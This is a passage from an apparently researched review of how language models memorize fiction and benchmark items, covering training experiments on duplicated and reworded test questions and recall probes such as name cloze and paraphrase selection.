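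These experiments leave open whether a model stores verbatim and gist memory in different places. If it did, someone could in principle delete the wording and leave everything else intact. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found reasons to doubt this. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. They continued training two copies of one intermediate version on the same data, but also trained one of them repeatedly on a set of new passages. The other copy was a control, showing what the model would have written without those passages.

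The control, which had never seen the passages, correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first copy had "memorized". Any competent model can predict that an open bracket will close, or which noun is likely to follow a certain verb. The first copy apparently had to memorize only some of the tokens and could predict the rest.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the model's internal state at individual words of a prompt with a state from unrelated text, and checked whether the next memorized word changed. Many memorized words did not change. Those that did depended mostly on states in the middle layers of the network, which represent more abstract features than the words themselves. They also transplanted states from the first copy into the control. This could make the control produce the next word or two of a passage it had not been trained on, but almost never the next four.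 In most layers, more than half of these successes did not require the first copy's weights for that layer. The control's own weights, learned from ordinary text, were sufficient.

The models' general behaviour is consistent with this account. They usually memorized natural passages better than the same tokens in random order, which we would not expect if they simply stored strings of tokens. Versions from later in training also memorized longer passages. But most of the experiments on the models' internals used a model with only 160 million weights, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of its scale in today's models.

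Huang and colleagues also found that light rewording does not reliably block verbatim recall. They applied published methods for removing memorized passages to a small model, then varied the prompts by replacing words with similar ones or starting at a different point. With two of the three methods, these variations raised the share of passages the model could still reproduce in full from 22% to 56%. A tester who changes a few words of a famous scene therefore can't assume that this will stop a model from recalling the original.

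Later work has complicated the picture without reviving the idea of two separate stores. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) identified 141 connections between components, 0.43% of those in the model, that control whether it recites. It suggests that a small circuit triggers recitation, while the recited content is spread throughout the network. That would explain why some interventions work well, since disabling the trigger could reduce recitation without erasing the content. For example, *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal in which switching off attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, in the highest layers reduced recitation but preserved performance.

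*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes attempts to create a separate store for memorized text. In the most direct version, texts repeated in training could change only one designated part of the network. Removing that part afterwards made the model worse at ordinary text, so the separation was incomplete.

An intervention can also suppress wording while much of the content survives. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) adjusted the internal states of a Pythia model as it wrote. With a weak adjustment, exact reproduction fell, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning without being exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of that rise is expected, because a recited passage with a few words changed is no longer exact but is still close in meaning. The measure, a similarity score from another model, also cannot distinguish remembered content from a sensible continuation that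 is similar by chance.

Developers can also prevent recitation during training. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes repeating Project Gutenberg passages up to 128 times in the training data while leaving selected tokens out of the training signal, so that the models were never trained to predict a complete sequence. Even after 128 exposures, the models' continuations overlapped with the real text no more than with unrelated Gutenberg books. This comparison covers only wording, so the models may still have learned how the novels end.

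## Training experiments: what copies and rewordings of test items do to scores

In *Hubble*, the models memorized test questions inserted into their training data but improved little or not at all on the rest of the benchmark. In *FictionalQA*, the models improved almost as much on events they had never read about as on those in their training data. Either effect can raise a benchmark score. To tell them apart on a real benchmark, researchers have to train a model on versions of some of the questions, then test it on both those questions and the rest.

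Early work on reworded questions left out the second half of that test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on rephrased questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models matched the scores of GPT-4, then the leading commercial model, so training on test questions can raise scores even when the questions are reworded. But the researchers measured the gain on the same questions they had rephrased, so it could have come from remembered answers, practice with that kind of question, or both.

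Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, trained the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items), and tested it on the original items from both halves. Their clearest results come from MuSR's murder mysteries.

### Three ways to rewrite a mystery

Each MuSR mystery is based on a tree of facts and clues, which Sprague and colleagues published with the stories. Spiesberger and colleagues gave these trees back to GPT-4, with the original prompts, to produce new versions of the 250 mysteries.

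In an invented example, an understudy poisons a pianist. The pianist's landlord is innocent, although he owned the poison, had access to her dressing room and burns his letters every night. In the closest kind of duplicate, the tree stays the same and GPT-4 writes a new story from it. In the next closest, one suspicious fact changes, so the landlord might dig in the garden at night instead of burning letters. In the most distant kind, everything about the innocent suspect changes, including where the landlord got the poison and how he could have reached the dressing room.

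The facts that show the understudy is guilty are the same in every version, so a model that had memorized the plot of any version could name the culprit in the original.

Spiesberger and colleagues made two duplicates of each kind for every mystery, and trained Olmo 3 Instruct on the duplicates of half the mysteries (125). This model does not normally reason at length before it answers, so they had a stronger "teacher" model, Claude Opus 4.5, write a step-by-step solution to each mystery, and included the solutions in the training data. In the test, Olmo 3 answered each question eight times, and they averaged the results.

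| Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% (all items) | 66.0% (all items) | 28.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New story, same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| One suspicious fact changed | 85.7% | 86.0% | 28.3% |
| All facts about the innocent suspect changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |

TrueDetective, in the last column, is a separate collection of detective puzzles that served as the control benchmark.

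Memory of particular plots cannot explain the gain on the unseen half, because the new training material contained no version of those 125 mysteries and the search of Olmo 3's earlier data had found nothing like them. Plot memory added nothing measurable on the seen half either. Exact copies gave the seen mysteries an advantage of 0.6 points, and the rewritten versions gave them none. With only 125 mysteries in each half, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but a gain of 20 points could not.

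### A third source of inflation

Olmo 3 apparently learned something common to all MuSR mysteries, perhaps the rule about means, motive and opportunity. That rule can serve as a checklist for any mystery from the same generator, but it would help little in the kitchen scene, where the main clue is a coat worn in August.

This would inflate a score without any memory of wording or gist, and checks for such memory would not detect it. Suppose model C remembers no stories and solves 60% of mysteries in general, but 80% of MuSR's kind because it has learned how they work. It would score 80% on the original mysteries, on reworded ones and on new ones from the same generator. It would also score 80% if the tester changed the murderer, since the checklist leads to the new culprit just as well. Its score would fall to 60% only on a different kind of mystery.

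A control benchmark should require the same ability as the original benchmark but be constructed differently, so that a real improvement raises scores on both, while shallow generalization raises scores on only the original. Dekoninck and colleagues have a similar category, benchmark-specific contamination.

### How much the controls can show

TrueDetective is a weak control. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that Olmo 3 started near chance, scoring 28.3% when random guessing gives about 24%. If the model guesses whenever it can't solve a puzzle, it solved about 6% of them before training. On MuSR, where guessing between two suspects gives 50%, the same calculation gives 32% solved before training and about 75% after. The same proportional improvement on TrueDetective would raise the score by only five or six points.

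The actual changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.5. This is weak evidence against a general improvement in detective reasoning, because the puzzles may have been too hard for a moderate improvement to change the scores. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran six general tests of science questions, reading and common sense to check that training had not damaged the model. No score on these moved by more than 1.4 points, but none of them tests mystery solving.

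The teacher's solutions are a bigger problem. Opus 4.5 solves 91.6% of the MuSR mysteries itself, and Olmo 3 may have learned from it how to work through a long story, list the evidence against each suspect and compare the lists. That would be a skill, at least in part, and it could help with mysteries of other kinds. When the researchers used a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, the gains were smaller:

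| Training material | Taught by Opus 4.5 | Taught by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| New story, same facts | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| One suspicious fact changed | 86.1% | 81.3% |
| All facts about the innocent suspect changed | 85.8% | 81.6% |

GPT-4.1 mini solves 84.0% of the mysteries. In each column, Olmo 3 scored a few points below its teacher, and the choice of teacher affected its score far more than the choice between copies and rewordings. This would be expected if Olmo 3 was imitating a method for solving the mysteries, but the results don't show whether that method was MuSR's checklist or something more widely useful.

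Spiesberger and colleagues also checked whether any text on similar subjects would have helped. As a control, they trained on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's training data that were closest to MuSR mysteries. Accuracy hardly changed, at 65.3% to 68.6% depending on which part of the data the texts came from. They conclude that duplication, not similarity of topic, causes the gain.

The first of two problems with that conclusion is that the "similar" texts were not very similar. The researchers measured similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computing the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best match for MuSR reached only about 0.4. On the programming benchmarks, almost no pairs below 0.35 were duplicates, while most of those above 0.8 were. The texts were therefore just the closest available, and probably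 didn't resemble a murder mystery much.

Spiesberger and colleagues also describe teacher solutions only for the duplicates. If the similar texts came without them, the two training sets differed in subject and in whether they contained Opus 4.5's reasoning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. A better control would use teacher solutions to mysteries constructed differently from MuSR's. If Olmo 3 then also improved by 20 points on MuSR, MuSR's particular structure would not explain the gain.

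The experiment therefore shows that a model can gain 20 points on mysteries it has never seen in any wording, after training on others from the same source. It is plausible, but less certain, that this gain is shallow. The 87% score greatly overstates how well Olmo 3 would do on other mysteries if it learned a checklist, but is partly deserved if it learned to weigh evidence.

### Logic puzzles and programming tasks

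The same experiment gave quite different results on two other benchmarks, ZebraLogic and MBPP. In ZebraLogic, a solver uses a list of clues to match, say, people with their drinks and pets. Spiesberger and colleagues made duplicates by paraphrasing the clues, shuffling their order, replacing the categories (colours might become shapes) or combining these changes. MBPP consists of short Python exercises, and its duplicates paired reworded tasks with newly written solutions that passed the original tests. The control benchmark for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval.

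| Training material | Change on seen half | Change on unseen half | Change on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On **ZebraLogic**, training on exact duplicates helped Olmo 3, but training on reworded puzzles did not. This may be because the puzzles offer no shortcut like MuSR's checklist. The solver has to carry out a long chain of eliminations, and practice on 500 examples may not make a small model much better at that. The result also counts against the simplest version of the teacher explanation, since the reworded puzzles came with worked solutions too. Training on puzzles with all three changes lowered scores by almost nine points on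 both halves, which has no obvious explanation.

The labels "seen" and "unseen" are also unreliable. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, an error its developers have since corrected, so many puzzles in the unseen half were not new to the model. The 6.5-point gain on that half could come partly from earlier memorization that the extra training made easier to use. ARC-Challenge is hardly related to ZebraLogic, since it contains no logic puzzles.

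On MBPP, exact copies mostly raised scores on the copied items, much as they did for the test questions in *Hubble*. Reworded tasks raised scores on both halves about equally, but raised the HumanEval score even more. The researchers' definition of a shallow gain excludes one that reaches a related benchmark. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that the reworded tasks were simply rich, high-quality teaching material. That seems likely, because they had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write several solutions to each task and comment on every line. They also warned that the MBPP figures were noisy. The two halves differed by about 6 points even in runs where the model had trained on neither, so the 2.4-point gain on the unseen half is weak evidence of improvement.

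Only MuSR shows equal gains on both halves with no gain on the control, and its control is the one near chance. Shallow generalization is therefore best treated as something that can happen. It probably happens most easily when a benchmark has a simple recurring pattern that its designers did not intend solvers to exploit. Story benchmarks that use a generator are obvious candidates. The risk is probably smaller for famous fiction, since dozens of novelists and screenwriters don't follow one template, although a series such as *CSI* has its own conventions.

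### A smaller dose

In the main experiment, Olmo 3 trained only on MuSR material. Real training data contains far less of any one benchmark, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another experiment with a mixture they considered realistic. They used MBPP to estimate how often semantic duplicates occur naturally. For each test item, they sampled 100 texts from the closest 0.1% of the training data, and on average about 40 were duplicates. That is about 4 duplicates in every 10,000 training texts.

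They then took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 in the seen half. They compared the result with an unaltered, clean mixture and with one that contained exact duplicates. Besides Olmo 3, they trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. After ten passes through the data, the scores were:

| Model and half of MuSR | Clean mixture | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
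|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen mysteries by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points compared with the clean mixture. All three differences were statistically significant, though the one for Olmo 3 was only just so (p = 0.037).

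Here exact copies produced strong memory of individual items. Qwen3.5 got every seen mystery right but only three quarters of the unseen ones. If we use the unseen score as the inference rate r in the earlier formula, we estimate that Qwen3 answered about 98% of the seen mysteries from memory after training on exact copies. After training on rewordings, Qwen3 scored 4.7 points higher on the seen half than on the unseen half, but the gap had already been 4.2 points before training. So the rewordings taught the models about MuSR in general and little about particular plots.

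The main experiment had found no such memory even with exact copies, possibly because of its training method. It used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, while the realistic runs followed the published recipe for Olmo 3 more closely. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that LoRA's smaller capacity to learn might push a model towards shallow templates, and reply that any such limit applies equally to all the training sets they compare. That reply supports the comparison between copies and rewordings, but it doesn't justify predicting how much of the gain would come from memory and how much from structure under a different training method.

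The size of the effect also depends on how long the models trained. After five passes, semantic duplicates had not improved Olmo 3's score on the unseen half, which was 56.5% against 57.4% with the clean mixture. Between the fifth and tenth passes, the clean version's score fell by 6.4 points, so more than half of Olmo 3's 11.4-point advantage comes from the clean version's decline. The Qwen models are better evidence because their clean versions improved over the same period. In the first version of the paper, a similar run raised Olmo 3's score on unseen items by 4.4 points and lowered Qwen3's by 1.6, and the researchers called the evidence mixed.

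Calling this "realistic" is also generous, because the rate of 4 in 10,000 applies to each test item separately. With 125 items, murder mysteries made up 5% of the whole mixture, the same share as the invented documents in *FictionalQA*. The estimate also comes from a benchmark of elementary programming tasks, which many tutorials and exercises repeat, whereas the natural rate for MuSR in the data the researchers searched was zero. The experiment is therefore a poor model of accidental contamination on the web, though it is a fair model of a developer who deliberately adds a batch of MuSR-like problems near the end of training.

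Timing matters because models forget. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, estimate that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training. A test item repeated ten times in the final stage is much more likely to affect the score than one seen early in training. Work on contamination in initial training also tends to find memorization rather than generalization. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes models of up to 344 million parameters whose training data included varying numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. More copies led to higher scores, but the improvement came from superficial memorization. This agrees with *Hubble*, though both studies inserted exact copies, not rewordings. A model may need many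 varied examples, close together in training, before it learns what they have in common.

### Why overlap filters do not solve the problem

Each of the string-matching filters missed almost all the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. Even together, they removed only 10.9% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and 0.6% of those from MBPP.

This is because most of the duplicates were not paraphrases. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the texts posed different problems that the same algorithm solves. Changing the length of the matching string would not catch these. Stricter matching can also remove the wrong texts. Yang and colleagues give an example of two unrelated multiple-choice questions that a filter treats as duplicates because they have the same answer options.

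A search by meaning does better but takes more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to convert 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of the initial training data, into the numerical form their similarity search requires. Even at similarities above 0.8, between 15% and 40% of the pairs were not duplicates, so another language model had to judge the candidates. The researchers checked its decisions by hand and found that it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

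Even a perfect filter would not prevent the kind of gain that Olmo 3 made on MuSR. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the unseen mysteries, which had no duplicates in the training material for a filter to remove. A developer could use MuSR's public procedure to generate thousands of new mysteries, discard any that resembled a test item, train on the rest, and truthfully report that the training data contained no test material.

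## Recall tests: what finished models can recite and retell

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with and without a particular novel. They can only give the finished model part of a story, or just its title, and see whether it supplies something that it could hardly know without having met the story before. Researchers call such a test a probe. For the invented novel in which Tobias steals the cellar key, the common probes would look like this:

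| Probe | What the model receives | Correct response | Memory it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The scene up to "It was the hottest day" | "of August, and he had kept his coat on" | Wording |
| Name cloze | The first two sentences, with "Ines" masked | Ines | Wording, sometimes gist |
| Choosing among paraphrases | The scene and three paraphrases of it | The original | Wording |
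| Source identification | The scene | The novel's title and author | Either |
| Retelling | The title | An account of the plot | Gist |
| Answering without the text | The title and "Who took the cellar key?" | Tobias | Gist |

### Continuing the text

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition for prefix continuation. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows some k-token passage in the training data and the model reproduces it exactly when given that passage. The model always picks its most probable next token, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model outputs "555-6789" when given "My phone number is".

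An exact-match test counts one different word in fifty as a failure, even if the model gave the right word almost as high a probability as the one it produced. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the probability of the true continuation. They split each 100-token passage in half, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and multiplied together the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50. They counted the passage as memorized if the product was at least 0.1%.

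That 0.1% threshold is strict. To reach it over 50 tokens, a model has to average about 87% probability per token, and the next word of a novel is rarely that predictable. A graded score also lets researchers compare the same passage under different conditions, which is why *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) uses one too.

The calculation requires the model's probabilities, so it suits open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 of them on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and calculated how much of the book each model could complete. The developers of the three models below all trained them on Books3, which contains both *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. Each percentage is the share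 of the book that the model would complete with at least the stated probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A book's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model can recite it. An average over many books is also a poor guide to any one of them. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorized practically all of *1984*, and it reproduced *Harry Potter* almost perfectly from the first few words of the first chapter. A benchmark based on famous novels needs a separate measurement for each novel.

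To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no continuation reached a probability of 10^-13 percent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They then tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book from Books3. It could complete only a few widely quoted passages, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

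More often, a recall test misses text that the model has memorized. With prefixes of up to 800 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B completed passages that it had failed to complete with shorter ones.

### Filling in a name

Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities and may refuse to continue a copyrighted text. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems with a test called the name cloze. The researchers took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, masked the name, and told the model to guess it. They used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction.

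The passages contain almost no clues to the missing name. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got 0%, and always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would have scored 0.6%. GPT-4 got 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first *Harry Potter* book and 62% on *Pride and Prejudice*. It averaged 24% on novels from before 1923, 24% on science fiction and fantasy, and only 3% on mystery and crime novels, although it got 72% on *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. GPT-4's memory for wording would therefore have been much less of a problem for a whodunit test built from lesser-known crime novels than for one built from the Holmes stories.

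Gist memory can help a model pass the name cloze, which Chang and colleagues treat as a test of exact memory. In one example, a man and his family go out to plant yams, and the answer is Okonkwo. A model that knew only that *Things Fall Apart* is about a yam farmer called Okonkwo could get this right. The problem is worst in books with one dominant character. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) point out in *OWL* that names such as Alice were overrepresented in the earlier passages. A model that recognised Wonderland and always answered "Alice" would have done very well.

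### Naming the source

Srivastava and colleagues balanced the names in their own version of the name cloze test and compared it with source identification on the same 20 novels. On average, the models they tested named the title and author of 63.8% of the English passages and 47.2% of the passages from official Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They then had the passages machine-translated into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no edition of any of the books. GPT-4o still named the source 69.4% of the time.

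GPT-4o cannot have memorized the wording of translations that did not exist, so it must have recognized the names and events or connected the passage to the English text. When it had to supply a masked name in the new translations, it got only 6.3% right. So a model can often tell which novel a passage comes from without being able to fill in a missing detail. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the two tasks, because the passages for source identification still contained the character's name, a strong clue.

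Source identification can detect even slight memory of a novel. Shuffling all the words of a passage lowered accuracy on the official translations by only 7%, so the models hardly needed intact sentences. A correct answer shows that a model can connect the passage to a title, but further questions are needed to find out how much more it knows about the novel, which may be nothing or the whole plot.

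These tests also have to use exactly the same version of a model as the benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 25% of its accuracy on the *OWL* probes after the precision of its weights was reduced to 8 bits, a common way to save computer memory.

### Picking the original from paraphrases

A passage and its paraphrases have the same content, so knowing the plot does not help anyone choose between them. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, used this to test memory for wording alone. The model sees a passage from a book along with three paraphrases by Claude 2, and has to say which of the four is the original. Because models tend to favour certain answer positions, the researchers repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. They applied several probes to older books, mostly bestsellers, that the models had probably seen:

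| Probe | ChatGPT | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation from 32 tokens | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Name cloze | 31.1% | 38.7% |
| Choosing among four versions | 72.0% | 73.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on the last probe and almost nothing on the first, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The low continuation scores may also include refusals, which Duarte and colleagues report as a frequent problem. Their name cloze also differed from the usual one, because they masked a common noun when a passage contained no name. But the ranking matches that in *Hubble*, where recitation was also the less sensitive test.

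A model might also pick the original because the other three sound like machine writing. Duarte and colleagues therefore ran the same test on books from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have seen, and used those scores as the baseline. Averaged over five models, an older book scored higher than a new one in about 92% of pairs. Ten human volunteers scored 34% and did better on the new books, so the older passages were not simply easier to spot. Some of the volunteers were not native speakers, though, and the older books had more formal English.

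Scores also depend on which model writes the paraphrases. Claude 2.1 ranked 95% of pairs correctly when Claude 2 wrote the paraphrases but 88% when ChatGPT did, which suggests that Claude recognised its own family's style. Testers should therefore use paraphrases from a different model family than the one being tested.

*DE-COP* produces one result for a whole book. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to score individual passages, which is more useful to a benchmark tester. A passage's score is the share of the 24 orders in which the model picks the original. The tester could then check whether a model does better on the benchmark questions whose passages it recognises.

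### Retelling the story

Gist probes are harder to score than verbatim probes because they have to accept different words for the same content. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024), a study of copyright, introduced one of the first automatic methods for doing this. The models it tested are now old, but the study is still useful because it measured wording and content side by side.

To test for literal copying, the researchers gave a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared its continuation with the next 50 words of the book. They measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They counted a score above 0.8 as copying.

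To test for non-literal copying, the researchers used study-guide summaries of 118 novels. GPT-4 extracted about twenty key events from each summary. They then gave a model the opening of a story based on one of those events and asked it to write an original story. They counted event copying if the story contained more than five of the novel's events, and character copying if it contained more than three of the novel's characters, excluding any mentioned in the prompt. They also asked 589 questions about the first 16 novels without supplying the text, and scored the overlap between the model's short answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100.

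| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 41.9 |

In the Llama models, literal copying and both kinds of non-literal copying rose with size. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, literal copying fell while both kinds of non-literal copying rose. GPT-4 probably remembered more of the wording than GPT-3.5 but recited less of it. Chen and colleagues caution that commercial models may have protections against copying, and in *Speak, Memory* an earlier version of GPT-4 had done much better than ChatGPT at filling in names from nearly all the best-known books.

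An experiment with the Llama models supports this reading. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers added a filter that rejects the next word whenever it would extend a string copied from the books. Literal copying by Llama 3 70B dropped from 10.5% to 0.6%, but event copying rose from 6.9% to 7.2%, character copying stayed at about 15.5%, and fact recall did not change. A tester who measured only literal copying would have concluded that the filtered model had memorized almost nothing from the books.

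Additional training to follow instructions had a broader effect. In Llama 3 70B, it cut literal copying to 0.2% and event copying to 1.2%, but fact recall fell only to 30.2. In Mixtral 8x7B, literal copying fell from 1.0% to 0.1%, while event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%. Most models people use have had this training, so recitation is a particularly poor guide to how much of a plot they know.

The columns of the table are not comparable with one another because the sets of books and the thresholds differ. Llama 3 70B's figures of 10.5 for wording and 6.9 for plot therefore do not show that it knew more wording than plot. Event copying is also a rather indirect measure of gist. The prompt asks for an original story, so a model that knows the plot well may follow that instruction and avoid the plot. The model used to find events in the stories also made mistakes, and human annotators judged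 that about a third of the events it reported were not there.

Fact recall is the more direct probe, and the easiest to adapt to a benchmark. The tester gives the model the story's title and the benchmark's questions, but not the passage. If the model answers "Tobias" without seeing the kitchen scene, it either recalled the story or guessed. With two people in the house, a guess is right half the time, so the tester has to compare the model's score with its score on similar questions about stories that no model can have seen in training.

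### Screening stories that should be new

Such stories are harder to find than one might think, and recall probes can help to check them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play characters in stories frozen partway through, and compared the result with the author's own continuation. A model that remembered the continuation could simply have acted it out. The researchers chose twenty English short stories that magazines had published in 2026 and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and ran five probes on every model:

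- **Recognition.** The model reads the first 300 words and tries to identify the work.
- **Name cloze.** It fills in one masked name in a passage of about 50 words.
- **Continuation.** It gets 60 words and has to give the exact words that follow. The score depends on how many four-word strings match and on the longest match.
- **Ending.** It predicts the ending from the title and a synopsis of the opening situation.
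- **Title.** It gets the title, author and place of publication, and says whether it knows the story.

Zhang and colleagues aimed to keep a story only if no probe on any of the six models gave evidence that the model knew the text. Several probes raised flags, but the researchers checked each one by hand and concluded that none came from memory. Some of the masked names were easy to guess, and in one story they were so easy that the researchers replaced it. The drama scripts repeat a header at the start of every scene, so a model could match several words of the real text without having read it. Other flags came from technical faults in running the models and disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. When a model correctly predicted a conventional ending, they attributed this to knowledge of the genre and kept the script.

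These decisions seem reasonable because the stories were very unlikely to be in the training data. The same results would be much harder to interpret for a well-known novel. If a model predicts that the quarrelling neighbours in a romance will marry, it may have memorized the book, or it may have learned how romances usually end. The only way to tell is to measure how often it predicts the endings of comparable unpublished romances. If it gets 60% of those right, then 65% on famous ones is little evidence of memorization.

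A clean result is informative only if the same five probes succeed on a story that the model certainly knows. Otherwise, a model that refuses to quote fiction or misunderstands the instructions will look the same as one that has never seen the story.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

The reasoning behind prefix continuation is that a model could not produce a long, unusual string by chance, so it must have trained on it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens in its training data whose second half it could complete exactly from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data. The new model could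 still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences.

The researchers searched the data for near-copies of a random sample of these sequences and found some for every sequence in the sample. A single changed character or word had been enough for a copy to escape deletion. The researchers then used a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. The share of sequences that the retrained model could complete dropped to about 1%, and most of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

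Near-copies are a serious problem for a court deciding whether a developer trained on a particular file, but they matter much less for a benchmark. A model that learned the kitchen scene from a fan's transcript with different punctuation still knows the wording, so its score is still too high. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had worked out an original piece of prose for itself. Their result is another reason to distrust overlap filters. In a further experiment, they trained models on garbled versions of a recent article that shared no long string with it, and some of the models could then reproduce the article word for word.

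Predictable patterns, by contrast, do cause false alarms, though probably rarely in fiction. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with an OLMo 2 model, found that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licences and other standard text. A novel contains little of that apart from its copyright page, and Cooper and colleagues' results on new books suggest that a model is very unlikely to complete 50 tokens of ordinary prose by guessing. A shorter probe is riskier, because a model might complete "hottest day" with "of August" without having seen the novel.

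### Holding a memory and using it

Even a model that passes every probe may not use its memory on the benchmark. Chang and colleagues found that the effect of memory depends strongly on the task. In one of two tasks, they gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage from each book and asked it to estimate the year the book was first published. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of the books with the highest name-cloze scores, and by 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. Style alone can't date a novel to within a year, even if it made the well-remembered books easier to date, so GPT-4 had presumably recognised those books and recalled their dates.

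The other task was to estimate how much time passes in the scene. GPT-4's estimates correlated with human judgements at 0.50 for the best-remembered tenth of books and 0.27 for the least-remembered tenth, but with so few books the difference was not statistically significant. When Chang and colleagues compared the top and bottom fifths, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.46. GPT-4 clearly remembered some of the books, but this helped little or not at all with a question that no summary or reference work answers.

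Story benchmarks contain both kinds of question. The culprit in a *CSI* episode is a fact about the episode, much like a publication date, whereas judging that a character seems resentful on page 40 is more like judging how much time passes in a scene. A tester should therefore worry more about the same recall score when the question is of the first kind.

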